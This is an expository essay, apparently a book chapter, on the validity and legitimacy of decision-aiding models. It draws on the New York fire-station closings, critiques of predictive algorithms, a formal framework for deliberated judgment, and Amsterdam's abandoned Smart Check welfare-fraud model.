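Computation can also be an obstacle to finding out what the client wants. The analyst can ask the client to judge some familiar cases, then fit a model to the answers, instead of asking how important each criterion is. Ouerdane takes this approach in *From Preference Elicitation to Explaining Decisions* (2022).

One such model sorts options into categories. It has a limit on each criterion and a list of sufficient coalitions, which are sets of criteria whose limits, if all met, are enough to qualify an option for a category. In Ouerdane's example, a journalist rates six cars. A car counts as at least good if it meets the limit on cost (17,250 euros) or acceleration (30 seconds to reach 100 km/h), and also the limit on braking (a score of 2.2) or road holding (a score of 1.9). Four cars qualify.

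A popular simplification gives each criterion a weight and accepts a car if the weights of the criteria it meets add up to at least a threshold. This model cannot express the journalist's rule. Under that rule, cost and braking together must reach the threshold, and so must acceleration and road holding, so the four weights add up to at least twice the threshold. But cost and acceleration together must fall short, and so must braking and road holding, so the same four weights add up to less than twice the threshold. No weights can satisfy both conditions, so the analyst needs the richer model.

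The richer model is harder to fit because the limits and the sufficient coalitions are both unknown, and each depends on the other. The coalitions would be easy to check if the analyst knew the limits. If meeting another criterion never hurts, there are 168 possible lists of sufficient coalitions for four criteria and 7,828,354 for six. With 100 examples, each limit can fall in up to 101 places, so six criteria allow up to about 8 × 10¹⁸ combinations of limits and coalition lists.

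Ouerdane's work translates the task into Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether every statement in a list can be true at once. Here the statements are ones such as "17,537 euros is an acceptable price" and "cost and braking are sufficient". SAT is NP-hard as well, but modern solvers use each contradiction they find to rule out many combinations at once. If the client's examples contradict one another, a MaxSAT solver can look for a model that reproduces as many of them as possible.

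Often many models fit the same examples. Imagine a seventh car that costs 17,000 euros, takes 31 seconds, and scores 2.5 for braking and 1.5 for road holding. It is good under the journalist's limits. If the price limit were 16,973 euros, the price of one of the six cars, all six would keep their ratings but the seventh would no longer be good. The recommendation would then depend on the solver's arbitrary choice of a limit. The analyst can check for this by using the solver to look for one fitting model that accepts the new car and another that rejects it. If both exist, the client should judge one more example.

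### What to report to the client

According to Bellenguez and colleagues, the analyst's duty to explain technical choices also covers algorithms and software. For the hospital's four suppliers, the explanation fits in a table:

| | Exact Kemeny | Footrule | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | W-Y-Z-X | Y-W-Z-X | W-Y-Z-X |
| Disagreements | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Guarantee for any ballots | The minimum | Twice the minimum | Four times the minimum |
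| Running time | Exponential in the worst case | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Always ranks a Condorcet winner first | Yes | No | Yes |

With 40 suppliers the optimal ranking may be unknown, but the analyst can report the gap between the best ranking found and the lower bound. Even when the gap is small, a different supplier may come first in the optimal ranking, so the analyst should also run the solver with the requirement that some other supplier comes first. The report should also state the time limit and the computer used, since a solver that stops after an hour may return a different ranking on a faster machine.

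A note to the hospital might read, "We looked for the ranking with the fewest disagreements and stopped after one hour. The best one we found has 1,040, and no ranking has fewer than 1,000, so ours is at most 4 percent above the minimum. Any ranking with a supplier other than W in first place has at least 1,050, so W is certain to be first. The order of the others could change if we ran the program longer."

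## Why a valid recommendation can still lack legitimacy

The hospital's buyers now know that supplier W comes first under Kemeny's rule and how far they can trust the rest of the ranking. A losing supplier may still ask why these five buyers made the decision, and the nurses who will use the supplies may ask why nobody consulted them. More computation will not answer either question. Researchers in decision aiding treat these as questions of legitimacy, separate from validity. They have good reasons to do so, although the best-known cases are less clear-cut than they first appear.

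### Four checks on a model

Landry, Malouin and Oral wanted analysts to check a model at each stage of its construction instead of once at the end. Pala, Vennix and Kleijnen, in *Validation in Soft OR, Hard OR and System Dynamics*, explain the four checks that they proposed in 1983. In the delivery firm, they would look like this:

| Check | What the analyst asks | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
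| Conceptual | Do the concepts and assumptions fit the problem as the people involved see it? | The driver cares about a decent lunch, and the model contains only minutes |
| Logical | Does the formal model express this view of the problem correctly, and does the program do what it should? | The program ignores one customer's opening hours |
| Experimental | Does the solution method find good answers at a reasonable cost, and how much do they change with the parameters? | A slightly different traffic estimate produces another tour |
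| Operational | Can the intended user apply the result, and does it help? | The dispatcher cannot turn the output into a list of stops |

Some authors describe the experimental check as a comparison with experimental data, but Pala and colleagues explain it as a test of the solution method. Another check is whether the data are accurate, sufficient and unbiased. Practitioners tend to do these checks together. *It Was a Magical Box* (2025), a study of people who build optimisation models, found that developers and experts in the field interpret the results jointly and check the data at the same time. They also want a model to run fast enough for its users, but seldom try to make it as fast as possible.

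Meinard and Tsoukiàs regroup the four checks by whether the model has to make sense to the analyst or to the client. To make sense to the client, the model has to be useful, fit into the decision process, and feel like the client's own.

Neither group includes the people who bear the consequences. Pala and colleagues give the example of an analyst who calculates the best output for a production line. If introducing the line means dismissing half the workers, they write, the political and personal concerns become hard or even impossible to model mathematically. The calculation may still correctly answer management's question.

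### The idea of a code

By the 1970s, analysts had built many models that few people used. Saul Gass, an operational researcher, blamed the analysts for failing to make users believe in the results. In *Model legitimisation in operational research*, Landry, Banville and Oral (1996) argued more broadly that putting a model to use changes an organisation, and that different people in it use the same model in different ways. A model therefore has to be legitimate as well as valid before the organisation will accept it. The paper treats validation and legitimation as overlapping but distinct activities.

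In their account, people legitimise something by judging whether it conforms to a "code" of values, norms and symbols, often without being aware of doing so. Drivers may take it for granted that nobody schedules a colleague's break without asking. The eastern tour would violate this norm even if its 312 minutes are correct. The owner's code may leave planning to the dispatcher, which would make the same tour acceptable. Meinard and Tsoukiàs complain that the 1996 paper never makes clear what the code is. This gap is serious because an analyst facing the owner and the drivers needs to know whose code counts.

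### The model that ran on a spreadsheet

Tsoukiàs once helped a large Italian company that was buying software on a massive scale and needed a rigorous way to evaluate it. At the end of the study, the general manager for information technology almost rejected the model because he thought it was too complicated for his staff. He changed his mind when the project manager told him that the whole procedure ran on a spreadsheet. To him, this meant that the model fitted what the organisation knew and wasn't just an academic exercise. The company used the model widely in the following years.

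The analysts had chosen the spreadsheet only because it let them build a prototype quickly, and the project manager had been pressing for something much more sophisticated. Meinard and Tsoukiàs conclude that a model valid for both analyst and client nearly failed a test of organisational legitimacy and passed only by chance.

But the manager worried about whether his staff could use the model, which the operational check also tests. One could say that he doubted the model's validity until the spreadsheet removed his doubt. The case shows that validity and legitimacy overlap, as the 1996 paper claims, but it is weak evidence that they differ.

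### Fire stations in New York

Another of their examples affected far more people. Between 1963 and 1968, fire alarms in New York rose from 116,000 to 227,000 a year, while the number of firefighters and engines hardly changed. Some fire companies (crews with their own engine or ladder truck) answered more than 8,000 alarms a year. In 1968 the city and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had worked mainly for the military, set up a joint institute to study the city's problems. Green and Kolesar (2004) recount its history in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*. Kolesar belonged to the institute's team that worked on fires.

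The team did much of what a textbook on validation would recommend. Its members went to fires, slept in firehouses, spent months cleaning the records and built a simulation to test new policies. Their most useful result was that the average distance an engine travels is roughly proportional to √(A/n), where A is the area of a district and n is the number of companies free to respond.

Using the formula leads a city to close companies where there are many. Suppose two districts of equal size have 16 and 4 free companies. Closing one raises the average distance by a factor of √(16/15) in the first district, or 3 percent, and by a factor of √(4/3) in the second, or 15 percent. A city that wants to save money with the least effect on travel distance will therefore close a company in the first district, even though that district may have 16 companies because it has more fires.

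In 1972 the city closed six companies and moved seven others. A budget crisis led to more closings, and by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. The firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods went to court and lost. According to Green and Kolesar, they lost partly because the analysis behind the closings was strong. Politics also influenced the choice of companies.

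The project's fiercest critics are the epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an excerpt from their book of 1998, argue that the closings mostly hit poor and minority neighbourhoods and set off an epidemic of building fires. They also attack the models themselves:

- The team judged fire protection by response times and the availability of companies, instead of deaths, injuries and damage. Response time ended at the alarm box, and the first water might reach the fire two to ten minutes later.
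- It timed 2,000 responses, but 11 of the 15 vehicles were based in Lower Manhattan and none was an engine.
- It sorted the city into seven classes of hazard and evened out response times within each class. The districts were so large and mixed that an average could conceal streets with many more fires.
- It assumed that two engines and two ladder trucks went to each alarm, when the standard was three engines and two ladder trucks.

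The last point affects the formula because n counts only free companies. If ten of the 16 companies in the first district are usually out, closing one multiplies the average distance by √(6/5), an increase of 10 percent instead of 3. An analyst who underestimates how many companies each alarm occupies will also underestimate the harm of closings in busy districts. Wallace and Wallace also cite a memo in which team member Edward Ignall asked what a minute of response time was worth and proposed comparing distances with recorded fire damage. They say that the closings went ahead on an unvalidated model.

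The dispute reached *Management Science* in 1980, when Wallace and Wallace, in *Rand-HUD Fire Models*, questioned the team's professional responsibility and competence. Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues (1980) replied, in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, that the couple had been making the same allegations for more than three years and that the article they attacked barely mentioned New York. Green and Kolesar report that the team's travel-time model has since held up in other cities. This answers part of the complaint about the sample of vehicles, but not the complaint that travel time was the wrong thing to measure.

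The cause of the fires is also disputed. The historian Bench Ansfield blames landlords who could insure buildings for far more than they were worth. The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?*, a review of Ansfield's book, cites a study suggesting that a federal insurance scheme led to 13,000 more fires in New York State in one year. Another review, Dissent's *The Bronx Still Burns*, dates the decline of arson to the years after 1977, when the city prosecuted more cases and insurers checked properties more carefully. Alarms had nearly doubled before the first closing, so the closings cannot have started the rise. They could still have made it worse, since any fire, including arson, does more damage when the nearest engine is gone.

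Meinard and Tsoukiàs present the project as technically successful but socially unacceptable. Given the critics' objections, this overrates the models. The choice of response time falls under the conceptual check, and the sample of vehicles under the data check. If the Wallaces are right about either, residents had reason to reject the recommendation for lack of validity alone.

The project's less famous work on staffing is a better example. The city kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock, although alarms peaked in the evening. The team devised several plans that matched staffing more closely to alarms, but the union defeated them all. Green and Kolesar attribute this to the union's political power and mention no technical objection. The city went ahead with the closings, although the analysis behind them was more questionable. Whether a city carries out a recommendation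 is therefore a poor guide to whether the recommendation is valid or legitimate.

The team also faced distrust that no model could have overcome. The mayor had hired RAND without consulting the city's agencies, and some agency staff took the researchers for spies. After several years the institute realised that it had no supporters outside the mayor's office.

### Acceptance without validity

People also accept procedures that fail formal tests. For example, most losers of plurality elections concede despite the rule's known defects. This proves less than it seems to, because every rule for combining rankings has defects, and voters who accept plurality may have decided which ones they can tolerate.

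The English exam grades of 2020 are a stronger example, because the government gave in to protests and replaced grades that had known error rates with teachers' grades that nobody could test. Policy analysts also work with models that they cannot check. In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges argues that such models can still be useful to analysts, and gives the example of combat models, most of which can never be adequately validated.

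### Four sources of legitimacy

Whether people accept something does not settle whether they ought to. Philosophers and political scientists disagree about what does. Most of the theories that Meinard and Tsoukiàs review base legitimacy on outcomes, procedures, procedures that lead to good outcomes, or law. New York's fire stations are a case where these theories can give different answers.

On an outcome theory, the closings were legitimate if they left the city in an acceptable state, for example if they did not expose poor residents to much greater danger. That depends on how many fires they made worse, which is unresolved. On a procedural theory, legitimacy depends on how the city decided. If the process must be participatory, a mayor who brings in outside experts without consulting the agencies has made a poor start, even if every station ends up in the right place.

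Epistemic theories combine the two. They locate legitimacy in good outcomes but judge decisions by their procedure, because a reliable procedure is the best available evidence of a good outcome. The team's simulations count in favour of its procedure, and the missing comparison with fire damage counts against it. Finally, some views, which Meinard and Tsoukiàs class as procedural, hold that a decision is legitimate if it follows all the relevant legal rules. The closings meet this standard, since they survived the lawsuits.

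Theories that base legitimacy only on procedure or only on outcomes each have trouble with some cases. Meinard and Tsoukiàs imagine a majority that votes to deny a minority access to education and health insurance. This decision is legitimate under a theory based only on the vote. But under a theory based only on outcomes, a benevolent expert could make legitimate decisions without ever consulting anybody. Rights are hard to classify as either procedure or outcome. For example, who has the right to vote is part of the state of a society and also determines how that society makes its decisions.

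### What people think is legitimate

Researchers can avoid the philosophical question by asking people whether they regard a process as legitimate. The answers measure perceived legitimacy. They can help a client predict whether drivers will follow a tour or residents will protest, but they can't replace a judgement on whether the process deserves support.

People can be mistaken when they support a recommendation. According to Wallace and Wallace, local politicians, including the Manhattan borough president Percy Sutton, supported the closings after officials assured them that new voice alarm boxes would make up for the lost companies. The Wallaces say that the boxes attracted false alarms and that many callers did not know how to use them. If this is right, the politicians supported the closings because of a false promise. Objections can be mistaken too, so neither protest nor its absence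 determines whether a recommendation is legitimate.

Meinard and Tsoukiàs add that there may be no settled opinion to measure. People often start to think about a procedure's legitimacy only when a researcher asks, and may change their minds on hearing a new fact, even an irrelevant one. The researcher also needs some view of what legitimacy is in order to word the question. They conclude that analysts cannot leave the normative question to moralists.

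### Legitimacy as justification

Meinard and Tsoukiàs borrow from deliberative democracy for their own theory. This school of political philosophy is about how people with different values can reach decisions acceptable to all of them. Its central idea is that the people who decide should justify their decisions by giving reasons to everyone concerned. Meinard and Tsoukiàs apply this idea to the theories of legitimacy themselves. The analyst draws arguments from any of these theories and combines those that suit the case, instead of choosing one theory.

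By their definition, support for a decision is legitimate if someone, usually the person who provides it, produces a justification that meets two conditions. It must convince the people the provider is dealing with (effectiveness), and it must be organised around an active search for as many and as varied counterarguments as possible (truthfulness). The justification is always provisional, because someone may raise a new objection later.

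In the delivery firm, the analyst might defend the western tour by its outcome (the driver can eat at noon), by the procedure (the driver and dispatcher commented on it) and by law (it respects the rules on breaks). The analyst would also ask people who took no part in the discussion what is wrong with the tour. Residents might complain about vans in their street, and the analyst would have to answer the complaints or change the tour.

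Meinard and Tsoukiàs claim that this theory encompasses all the others, but it does so only by reducing them to arguments. For an outcome theorist, denying a minority its basic rights is illegitimate even if an eloquent analyst has convinced everybody, including the minority. Under the definition, the loss of rights counts against the policy only if somebody raises it as an objection and presses it. Because justifications are provisional, anyone can do so later, but until then the policy counts as legitimate. An outcome theorist therefore has good reason to reject Meinard and Tsoukiàs's claim.

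### Is this validity for a wider circle?

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that analysts need a concept of legitimacy separate from validity. Landry, Malouin and Oral themselves said that validity has no meaning without a context. If the analyst counts the driver and the residents as participants and includes their concerns among the points of view, many complaints about legitimacy become complaints about ordinary faults in the model, such as the missing lunch stop and the choice of response time in New York.

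Some complaints can remain even when a recommendation is valid. If the analyst correctly guesses that the driver wants the lunch stop and includes it without asking, the model is identical to the one a conversation with the driver would have produced. It recommends the same tour, and the conceptual, logical and experimental checks give the same results. Yet the driver can object that nobody asked, which would not be true after a conversation. Since the models don't differ, the objection has to concern the process.

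It is clearer not to count whether a model feels like the driver's own as part of its validity, although the word can be stretched that far. The two kinds of complaint call for different remedies. The analyst can fix a missing lunch stop alone, whereas a driver who was never asked needs a conversation, and possibly a say in the next decision. Gass also pointed out that confidence belongs to a particular user and not to the model, so if validity depended on it, one model would have as many levels of validity as it has users.

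### Would enough accuracy be enough?

Software that predicts what individuals will do makes it tempting to let accuracy settle the matter. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction, as COMPAS does. Developers defend such systems as accurate, efficient and fair. The paper studies eight of them and finds that seven objections apply to each:

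- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A defendant who is likely to miss a court date may need a reminder or a bus ticket more than a cell.
- The data record something other than what matters, such as arrests instead of crimes.
- The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict for individuals, whatever the method.
- Accuracy differs between groups, and changes to the algorithm alone cannot remove the causes.
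- Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up the time and money that the system was supposed to save.
- People adapt their behaviour to the score, which makes it less informative.

Better data and methods could weaken several of these objections, particularly those about training data and unpredictability. Others would remain even if a model could forecast without error which buildings in New York will burn next year. The city would be better informed, but it would still have to choose between stationing an engine nearby, forcing the landlord to make repairs and moving the tenants out. It would also have to decide who pays, and a tenant who disagreed would still need someone to appeal to.

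The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the general mistake of inferring that a person has authority over others because they know more about what ought to happen.

Defenders of prediction can fairly answer part of the critique by pointing out that a judge who decides about bail without software also predicts, often without keeping any record of errors. Wang and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developers, but if existing practice is untested too, rejecting the software may preserve a worse method. Accuracy is therefore relevant and sometimes decisive. If everyone agrees that the ambulance should take the quickest route, the more accurate travel-time estimates should be used. But accuracy cannot settle disputes about what to aim for, what to do about a prediction or who should decide.

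### Participation, explanation and power

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher assumes that the software works well. He argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that algorithms can undermine both participation and understanding even while improving the results. He separates the worry that organisations collect and use data in secret from the worry that people cannot follow the systems' reasoning, and he gives more weight to the second. He considers both resisting such systems and adapting to them, and doubts that either will fully remove the threat.

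New York residents could have followed the reasoning behind the closings. Wallace and Wallace note that the two models used contain nothing more difficult than a square root, and accuse officials of presenting them as too complicated for citizens to understand. A resident with a pocket calculator could have checked why a busy district was losing a company. The obstacle was that officials did not explain the reasoning, which is easier to fix than the complexity of a large neural network.

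In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that power over others has to follow proper procedures and be exercised by people with the authority to use it. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to find out whether these conditions are met. Officials and companies that exercise power through opaque software therefore owe an explanation to the community as well as to the individual whom a decision affects. On this view, an explanation can be just as useful when it shows people that someone has exceeded their authority as when it wins them over.

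A common reply is that people's reasoning is opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics often hold software to a higher standard than human officials, who cannot report what goes on in their brains either. This argument is convincing against anyone who insists on seeing every step of a computation, but Lazar asks for something institutions already expect of officials, which is enough information to judge whether they applied the right rules and had the authority to apply them. The city could have provided this by publishing the square-root formula, the hazard classes and the name of whoever approved the list of closings.

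### Persuasion and disagreement

Meinard and Tsoukiàs require that a justification convince people. This could reward manipulation, since a skilled propagandist would meet the requirement more easily than an honest but clumsy analyst. Meinard and Tsoukiàs introduce the truthfulness condition to deal with this danger. People usually mislead by stressing the convenient facts and omitting the rest, so someone who actively looks for counterarguments, especially among outsiders and marginalised people, will find it very hard to mislead.

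This requirement guards against omissions, but less well against false answers. Had officials asked Bronx firefighters what was wrong with the voice alarm boxes, they would probably have heard about the false alarms. But an official could also collect every objection and convince the audience by answering each with invented figures. The definition must therefore also require that other people be able to check the answers, a requirement that Lazar's argument supplies.

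One can also object that an "active search" has no definite end, and that five minutes might be enough to satisfy the condition. Meinard and Tsoukiàs reply that there are infinitely many possible counterarguments, so nobody can achieve an absolute justification, and analysts should aim for the best one achievable in the circumstances. This reply is reasonable, and it lets an observer say that a month of interviews is better than five minutes at a desk, but it does not tell the analyst when to stop searching.

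The condition may also demand too much where people disagree. John Rawls wanted political justifications to be acceptable to all "reasonable" citizens, and Estlund objected that many different groups could call themselves reasonable. Meinard and Tsoukiàs think they can avoid deciding whom to convince. They write that if the search for counterarguments is thorough and the defence against them effective, the justification will by definition convince everyone. But this assumes that argument can win everyone over, which is in doubt. In the dispute over evening crews, the firefighters may have understood the analysis perfectly and simply not wanted to work more evenings, and a better argument would not have changed their hours.

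The theory is easier to defend if people need to be convinced only that the decision procedure was acceptable. Someone who voted for the losing candidate can still accept the result of an election. The firefighters might likewise have accepted a plan they disliked if their union had helped set the limits on evening work and an arbitrator had heard their objections. This kind of legitimacy can be achieved more often, but it gives procedure a special status that Meinard and Tsoukiàs wanted to avoid.

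It also raises the question of how much participation a good procedure needs. Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that involving more people in more decisions takes a lot of resources, creates injustices of its own and duplicates existing institutions. He would rather make public administration more democratic. This is a fair objection to holding a public meeting about every parameter. It is less helpful when the complaint is partly about the existing institutions, as it was for residents whose own representatives supported the closings.

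Meinard and Tsoukiàs acknowledge that they have no solution to the problem of representation. An analyst usually talks to a few trade unionists, elected politicians or members of a steering committee, who may accept a justification that the people they represent would reject. An analyst also cannot justify everything a recommendation rests on. The fire model used hazard classes, travel times and alarm records that other people had partly produced for other purposes, and somebody has to choose which to defend in public and which to take for granted.

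## Producing a justification and testing it against objections

Meinard and Cailloux (2020), in *On justifying the norms underlying decision support*, point out that every recommendation depends on norms, such as the rule that each nurse's vote counts equally. They find that many authors promote particular norms, but that nobody tells analysts how to choose among them. They propose practical rules to help the analyst and client decide together whether to adopt a norm. Their approach includes actively searching for counterarguments, which Meinard and Tsoukiàs later made part of their definition of legitimacy.

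### From norms to a written record

Suppose the emergency department's vote has produced the ten-hour shift pattern, B. The analyst could then proceed like this:

1. State the norms behind the recommendation. The Borda count treats all nurses alike and gives credit for second places. It takes account of patients only if the nurses thought of them when they voted.
2. List the people who may object. Besides the nurses who preferred another pattern, they include agency nurses, who had no vote, patients, and laboratory staff whose hours depend on the department's.
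3. Ask them for counterarguments. "What would go wrong for you under pattern B?" is a better question than "Do you agree with pattern B?" The analyst should also visit the night shift, since its nurses rarely come to meetings.
4. Answer each objection or change the recommendation. If someone fears that long shifts cause mistakes, the analyst can check the records of wards that already work ten hours. If a nurse objects that a shift from eight to six ends just as the nursery closes, no data will help, but the department can start some shifts at seven.
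5. Record the objections that remain unanswered, and who decided to go ahead despite them.
6. Stop searching, and set a date for looking at the objections again.

The last step is the hardest to specify. One workable rule is to stop after a fixed number of consecutive interviews produce no objection that would change the recommendation. If one in ten staff members has a serious objection that nobody has raised, ten interviews with randomly chosen people have about a 35% chance of missing it, and thirty have about a 4% chance. Ten interviews may be enough for a shift pattern, which the department can revise after three months, but they would not be enough for a new hospital wing.

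Meinard and Tsoukiàs expect two practical problems with the search. Marginalized people often express their arguments in ways that don't fit a formal report, and a justification that answers every objection may become too long for anyone to follow. The analyst can keep a full log and publish a page or two about the objections that came closest to changing the result.

### When a claim is justified for one person

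In the fourth step, an answer to an objection is useful only if it convinces the person who objected, and people change their minds. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2019) models this for a single person who wants to take a stance on some claims. The person's deliberated judgment consists, roughly, of the claims they would consider well grounded after taking all the relevant arguments into account. The idea draws heavily on John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which new arguments no longer change a person's opinion.

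A perspective, in this framework, is everything that determines how the person reacts to arguments at a given moment, including the arguments they have in mind and their mood. The other definitions build on it:

- An argument s supports a claim t if the person thinks that, if s holds, they should endorse t.
- An argument s′ trumps s in a perspective if the person then thinks that s′ makes s ineffective.
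- An argument is decisive if no argument trumps it in any perspective.
- A claim is justifiable if at least one decisive argument supports it.
- A claim is untenable if, for every argument that supports it, some decisive argument trumps that argument in every perspective.

A person's deliberated judgment is the set of justifiable claims. It depends only on that person's own standards, so an argument can be decisive for them even if it is bad.

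The owner of the delivery firm might consider the claim that the firm should use the western tour, which takes 327 minutes. The eastern tour takes 312 minutes on ordinary days and 352 when the ring road is slow. She hears three arguments:

| | Argument | Effect on the owner |
|---|---|---|
| a | The driver can stop for lunch. | Supports the western tour |
| b | The western tour takes 15 minutes longer, and the firm pays for them. | Trumps a |
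| c | The ring road is slow on four days in ten, so the eastern tour takes 328 minutes on average. | Trumps b |

Argument a is not decisive, because b trumped it before the owner heard c. But the analyst can combine a and c into a new argument, d: "The driver can stop for lunch, and although the western tour takes longer on ordinary days, it does not take longer on average." This argument already includes the reply to b. If no argument trumps d for the owner, the claim is justifiable for her, even if she rejects it today because she has not heard d.

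Now the driver remarks that the traffic records were made during two months of roadworks that have since ended. If the owner thinks this trumps c and d, the claim loses its decisive support. That does not make it untenable, because b is not decisive either (c trumped it for a while). To show the claim is untenable, someone would have to combine b with the driver's remark into an argument that the owner accepts in every perspective.

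Whether the driver's remark changed her deliberated judgment depends on which arguments count, and Cailloux and Meinard allow two readings. The narrower one, which they expect analysts to use, counts only the arguments available around the time of the decision, so the judgment can change when somebody thinks of a new argument. If all possible arguments count, including undiscovered ones, the judgment is fixed, but nobody can know it for certain.

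Two incompatible claims can both be justifiable. For example, a person may equally trust two weather forecasts, one that predicts rain and one that predicts no rain. An analyst who finds a client in this position should tell the client so instead of quietly picking one of the claims.

The driver may also disagree with the owner about the same arguments. If he never accepts that fifteen minutes of wages trump a lunch stop, argument a may be decisive for him from the start. The framework describes one person at a time, so the analyst has to question both of them.

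### What questioning a person can test

Nobody can observe a deliberated judgment directly, since that would require putting the person in every possible perspective. The analyst can ask the owner whether b trumps a, a trumps b, or neither. If she answers that b trumps a, this is true in at least her current perspective, but her answers can never establish that it is true in every perspective.

Cailloux and Meinard therefore test a model of the person's judgment, made up of claims, arguments for them and replies to counterarguments. The model passes if it meets three requirements:

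- The person agrees that the model's arguments support its claims.
- Whenever the person thinks that a counterargument trumps one of these arguments, the model has a reply that the person thinks trumps the counterargument.
- Whenever an argument supports a claim that the model leaves out, the model has a counterargument that the person thinks trumps it.

They prove that a model that passes the test captures the deliberated judgment exactly if four conditions hold. First, the person wavers about whether one argument trumps another only if some further argument trumps the first. Second, if a decisive argument always defeats an objection, one can restate the original argument so that it anticipates the objection and attracts no new ones. Third, no argument has infinitely many counterarguments. Fourth, no chain of counterarguments goes on forever or leads back to its beginning.

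Part of the condition about wavering is easy to check. If the owner accepts argument c on Monday and rejects it on Thursday, and nobody can name an argument that changed her mind, her mood may be responsible and the theorem does not apply. Cailloux and Meinard then look for weaker conditions.

A limitation that is harder to overcome is that the requirements cover all arguments, while an analyst knows only some. In one of the paper's examples, a politician is considering a promise to spend more on biodiversity than on foreign relations, because a large survey suggests that voters would approve. The analyst finds two counterarguments in the literature: the survey's measure is rough, and biodiversity in general is too abstract to value. The analyst also finds a reply to each, predicts that the politician will accept the replies, and can test this in a conversation. Even if the politician does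 accept them, a single objection the analyst hasn't found could still refute the model, if the politician accepts it and there is no reply.

### Representatives and inherited tools

To test the owner's judgment, the analyst has to question only the owner. In public decisions, the analyst usually has to question representatives instead of everyone concerned, and Meinard and Tsoukiàs consider this one of the main obstacles to legitimacy.

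A union delegate who has sat through six meetings may accept a recommendation that colleagues would still reject, because they have not heard the arguments that changed the delegate's mind. The analyst can test for this by giving a short version of the justification to some randomly chosen members who attended no meetings. If they raise objections that the delegate has already dropped, the analyst has not yet justified the recommendation to them.

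The other obstacle is the reuse of earlier tools. Meinard and Tsoukiàs describe an analyst who relies on other people's software, data or methods as a client of earlier analysts, and they count themselves among the clients of Pythagoras and Aristotle. They note that the further back one goes, the harder it becomes to ask those analysts anything.

The analyst can choose which inherited parts to re-examine by listing them and asking which would change the recommendation if replaced by a defensible alternative. The delivery firm doesn't need to re-examine Pythagoras's theorem, but it should check the speeds in its digital map if the map's makers measured them with private cars. The two tours differ by only fifteen minutes, and a loaded van may be slowed more on some roads than on others.

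### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Both obstacles affected Amsterdam's attempt to use a model to select welfare applications for investigation. A caseworker reviews each application and can send a suspicious one to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would make the first selection. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and reduce bias. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations, puts the expected benefits at €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared debt collection.

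The team chose an explainable boosting machine for Smart Check, which adds up contributions from its inputs so that staff can see what raised a score. The model had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can reveal ethnicity. The model flagged applications with a score above 0.56. An investigator then checked whether the flag was reasonable, a second investigator examined the case, and a third employee decided on the benefit.

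The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so its training labels reflected the judgements of the people who carried them out. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people.

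The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. But after three meetings, the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, recommended in March 2022 that the city stop. The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections. The council considered inputs such as year of birth discriminatory. It thought that processing so much personal data was out of proportion to the few irregularities the city would find. It also objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The team removed age and some other inputs and continued the project.

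Two months later, the team ran the first version and found that it was biased. The model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 percent of those with it. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city had chosen to measure bias by the share of each group wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Under another fairness criterion, the share of flags that were wrong, Dutch applicants were at a disadvantage, with 39.6 percent compared with 33.3 percent for applicants without Dutch nationality.

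To correct the bias, the team changed the weights of the training cases. Among those labelled investigation worthy, it gave less weight to cases of non-Western applicants and more to cases of Western applicants. It did the reverse for the remaining cases. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city had never tested for that. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall did not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

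In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased, while the share of flags that proved justified barely changed compared with the caseworkers' process. The city gives a more favourable account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

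The evidence does not fully settle this disagreement. Privacy law kept Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual records, so it relied on totals that city staff calculated. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so there was no parallel result to compare it with, but the Pulitzer Center article describes a human review of the same applications.

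The sample also limited what anyone could learn about smaller groups. If 160 of the 1,600 applicants were migrant women and the model wrongly flagged 16 of them, the true rate of wrong flags for this group could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 16 percent. The pilot could therefore neither confirm nor dismiss De Zwart's worry.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. He later told the city council that he would have found a biased algorithm "very difficult to justify". The council agreed with his decision the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

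### Which objections better results would have answered

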